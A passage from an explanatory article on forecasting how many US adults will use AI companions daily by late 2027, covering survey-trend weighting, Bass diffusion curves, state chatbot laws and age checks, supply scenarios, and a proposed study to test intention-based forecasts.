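| Non-intender adoption rate | 2% to 15% | 7.8% to 11.5% | 3.7 points |
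| Daily users as a share of ever users | 24% to 37.5% | 6.2% to 9.7% | 3.5 points |
| Follow-through rate | 20% to 60% | 9.0% to 10.3% | 1.3 points |
| Share of intenders | 5% to 15% | 9.2% to 10.2% | 1.0 point |

The share of people who intend to use an AI companion and the rate at which they follow through matter least to this forecast, although intention research focuses mostly on them. Choosing the poll in step 1 removes most of the uncertainty in the first row and takes no extra work.

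### Step 5: combine the survey with the trend

The forecaster now has two figures for December 2027, 6% from the trend and 9.7% from the survey. A standard way to combine them is to weight each in inverse proportion to the square of its typical past error, so if one source's typical error is twice the other's, it gets a quarter of the other's weight.

Neither source has a record for companions, so the errors are assumed: 2 points for the trend and 4 for the survey. Two points is plausible for the trend because sampling error alone could make two AP-NORC polls differ by up to about 2.4 points with no change in behaviour. The survey deserves a larger error because it depends on more guesses. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2:

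combined forecast = 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 9.7% = 6.7%

Equal weights would give a forecast of 7.8%. One reason to give intentions more weight is that forecasts based on them were more accurate than extrapolation in Armstrong and colleagues' data on cars and wireless service. But those researchers could correct each forecast using purchases from an earlier period, which nobody can yet do for AI companions.

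A forecast of no change may also be too crude for a product that is still spreading. The usual alternative is the Bass diffusion curve, named after the marketing researcher Frank Bass, who published it in 1969. It assumes that some people adopt a product independently and others because they see people using it. In a simple yearly version:

new users this year = (p + q × A / M) × (M − A)

A is the share of the population that has already tried the product, and M is the ceiling, the share that ever will. The number p measures how readily people start on their own, and q measures how strongly existing users influence everyone else. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to imitate. It speeds up as A rises, then slows down as A approaches M and few potential users remain.

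Forecasters most want to know the ceiling, but they can learn little about it from early data. The two invented products in this table have ceilings of 25% and 60%.

| Year | Ever used, ceiling 25% (p = 0.04, q = 0.58) | Ever used, ceiling 60% (p = 0.0167, q = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| 6 | 15.7% | 17.5% |
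| 8 | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 47.1% |

For five years, the two products' adoption curves stay within half a percentage point of each other, too close for an ordinary poll to tell apart. By year 10, one product has nearly twice as many users as the other. Forecasters can tell where uptake will level off only once growth has clearly begun to slow.

YouGov's 16% and 14% might mean that AI companion use has already reached its ceiling, or they might be two noisy readings from a rising curve. Two readings are too few to determine the curve's three unknown numbers. Taking the ceiling from a poll, such as the 28% in 2026 who had used AI for companionship or would consider it, would mean assuming that nobody who rejects the idea will ever change their mind. Step 3 was meant to avoid that assumption. The curve also counts only people's first use, so it can't show how many quit. For a one-year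 forecast, it adds little to the no-change figure.

### Step 6: allow for changes in supply

So far the calculation assumes that companions in late 2027 will be about as available and appealing as they are now. New laws could make them harder to use. Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to direct people who express suicidal thoughts to help. Neither requirement seems likely to deter many adults from using companions.

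Most of the stricter rules protect children, who aren't part of this forecast, but age checks could affect adults too. A California law signed in September 2026 requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Most of the law's new duties start on July 1, 2027. It defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so it probably covers some general chatbots as well as dedicated apps.

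An adult using a phone app may hardly notice the age check, because the phone's operating system will pass on their age bracket. If California adopts its proposed rules, someone using a web browser may have to get a facial age estimate or show identification. People who are embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot may be especially reluctant to do either. If a company treats everyone as a child instead, adults would get a chatbot that by default doesn't remember earlier conversations, which would make it a worse companion.

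New York has gone further on design with a law that, from January 1, 2027, bans companion chatbots from using a dozen features with anyone under 18, including suggestions that they have emotions or a real relationship with the child. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification.

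Some of these rules may never have their full effect. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules. Congress might also add its own restrictions. A Senate committee has approved child-safety proposals that cover chatbots, though they conflict with a package the House has passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

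Changes to general chatbots could instead increase companion use. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, from September 2026, announces "always-on agents" that keep working on projects and everyday tasks. OpenAI presents them as assistants, not friends, but some people who start using a chatbot for practical tasks come to use it for companionship, and an assistant that is always present would give them more opportunities to do so. OpenAI also launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) notes that some teenagers already use ChatGPT for companionship. Those who are 17 now will be adults by the forecast date.

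The forecaster can turn this into scenarios. Every probability and effect in this table is assumed.

| Scenario for 2027 | Probability | Effect on daily use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply stays much as it is | 50% | none | 6.7% |
| Age checks and default limits put adults off | 20% | a quarter lower | 5.0% |
| General chatbots become much more companionable | 30% | half as high again | 10.0% |
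| Weighted average | | | 7.4% |

If the two errors assumed in step 5 are independent, the combined forecast has a typical error of about 1.8 percentage points. Using that error within each scenario gives a 90% range of roughly 3% to 12%. This range includes both the expert panel's median forecast of 10% for the end of 2027 and a fall to half the 2025 level.

### The case for a simpler rule

A much shorter method is to divide the 10% who state an intention by a standard factor for hypothetical bias. A factor of 2 gives 5%, a factor of 3 gives 3.3%, and Murphy and colleagues' median of 1.35 gives 7.4%.

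The best argument for this rule is that it gives the forecaster less room to choose the answer. The longer calculation needs more than a dozen assumed numbers, and someone who expects a boom in AI companions can produce one by setting the non-intender adoption rate at 15% and describing that as cautious. With the simple rule, the forecaster can commit in advance to a single factor drawn from dozens of studies. Each extra assumption can also add error, and no study has yet followed people from their plans to their use of companions, so nobody can show that the six-step calculation is more accurate than the simple rule. With the numbers used here, the two methods give fairly similar forecasts.

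The agreement is mostly luck, though. The rule doesn't specify whether its 5% refers to people who have ever used a companion or people who use one daily. If it means ever used, the forecast is far below the 16% AP-NORC has already measured. If it means daily use, the forecast looks sensible, but the calculation doesn't account for how often people use a companion. The factors were also estimated from amounts of money, and many companions are free. Because the rule depends entirely on one survey answer, any problem with the question also affects the forecast. With a factor of 2, YouGov's two polls on emotional bonds, a week apart in October 2025, would have produced forecasts of 6% and 3%.

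For anyone persuaded by the argument for simplicity, the no-change forecast from step 2 is a better option. It is a single number, hard to manipulate, and based on people's reports of daily use. The six-step correction is worth doing only if it proves more accurate than the no-change forecast.

### A study to test the correction

Researchers could recruit adults from a probability panel in early 2027 and randomly divide them into two groups before mentioning AI companions. The first group would say whether they had ever talked to an AI for company or emotional support. Those who hadn't would then estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, their chance of doing so by June 30, 2027, and by the end of that year, as well as their chance of doing so every day in December 2027.

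The second group would answer a survey of the same length about something unrelated, such as travel. Researchers couldn't ask this group even about past use of AI companions, because the question might make people think about trying one.

A year later, both groups would report whether they had used an AI companion, when they started, and how often they use one now. Researchers would use the starting dates to exclude people in the second group who were already users at the start of the study. Any remaining difference in uptake between the groups would show the effect of being asked.

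The researchers would also ask everyone for records of use, but they should wait until the end of the study, because people who know that someone will see their chats may change what they write. App records could show how often someone opened Replika, but researchers would need the conversations themselves to know whether someone used ChatGPT for companionship or for something else, such as cooking. A program on the participant's own device could classify the saved conversations and send back only the number of days that included companionship. People who agree to this may be unusual, so researchers would need to compare their answers with those of people who refuse. The program would also miss any deleted conversations.

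The study would have to be large, mainly because intenders are rare. This estimate counts anyone who gives a chance of at least 50% as an intender and assumes that 10% of non-users do so. Researchers would then need to follow up about 3,700 people who were non-users at the start to measure a follow-through rate of 40% to within 5 points. With the same sample, they could measure a non-intender adoption rate of 5% to within about 0.7 points, and with a second group of the same size, they could measure the effect of being asked to within about 1.3 points. If 70% of people stayed in the study and 16% were users at the start (both assumed), each group would need to begin with about 6,300 adults. If only a third of participants shared their records, the margins for logged use would widen to about 9 points for intenders and 1.3 for non-intenders.

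Before the follow-up, the researchers should publish several forecasts of total uptake, including no change, the average stated probability, the corrected figure and stated interest divided by 2. The study would test each method on only one total, however many people take part, so a poor method could be the most accurate by chance. Repeating the study with new people every year, and in several countries, would gradually build the record of past errors that forecasters have to assume in step 5.
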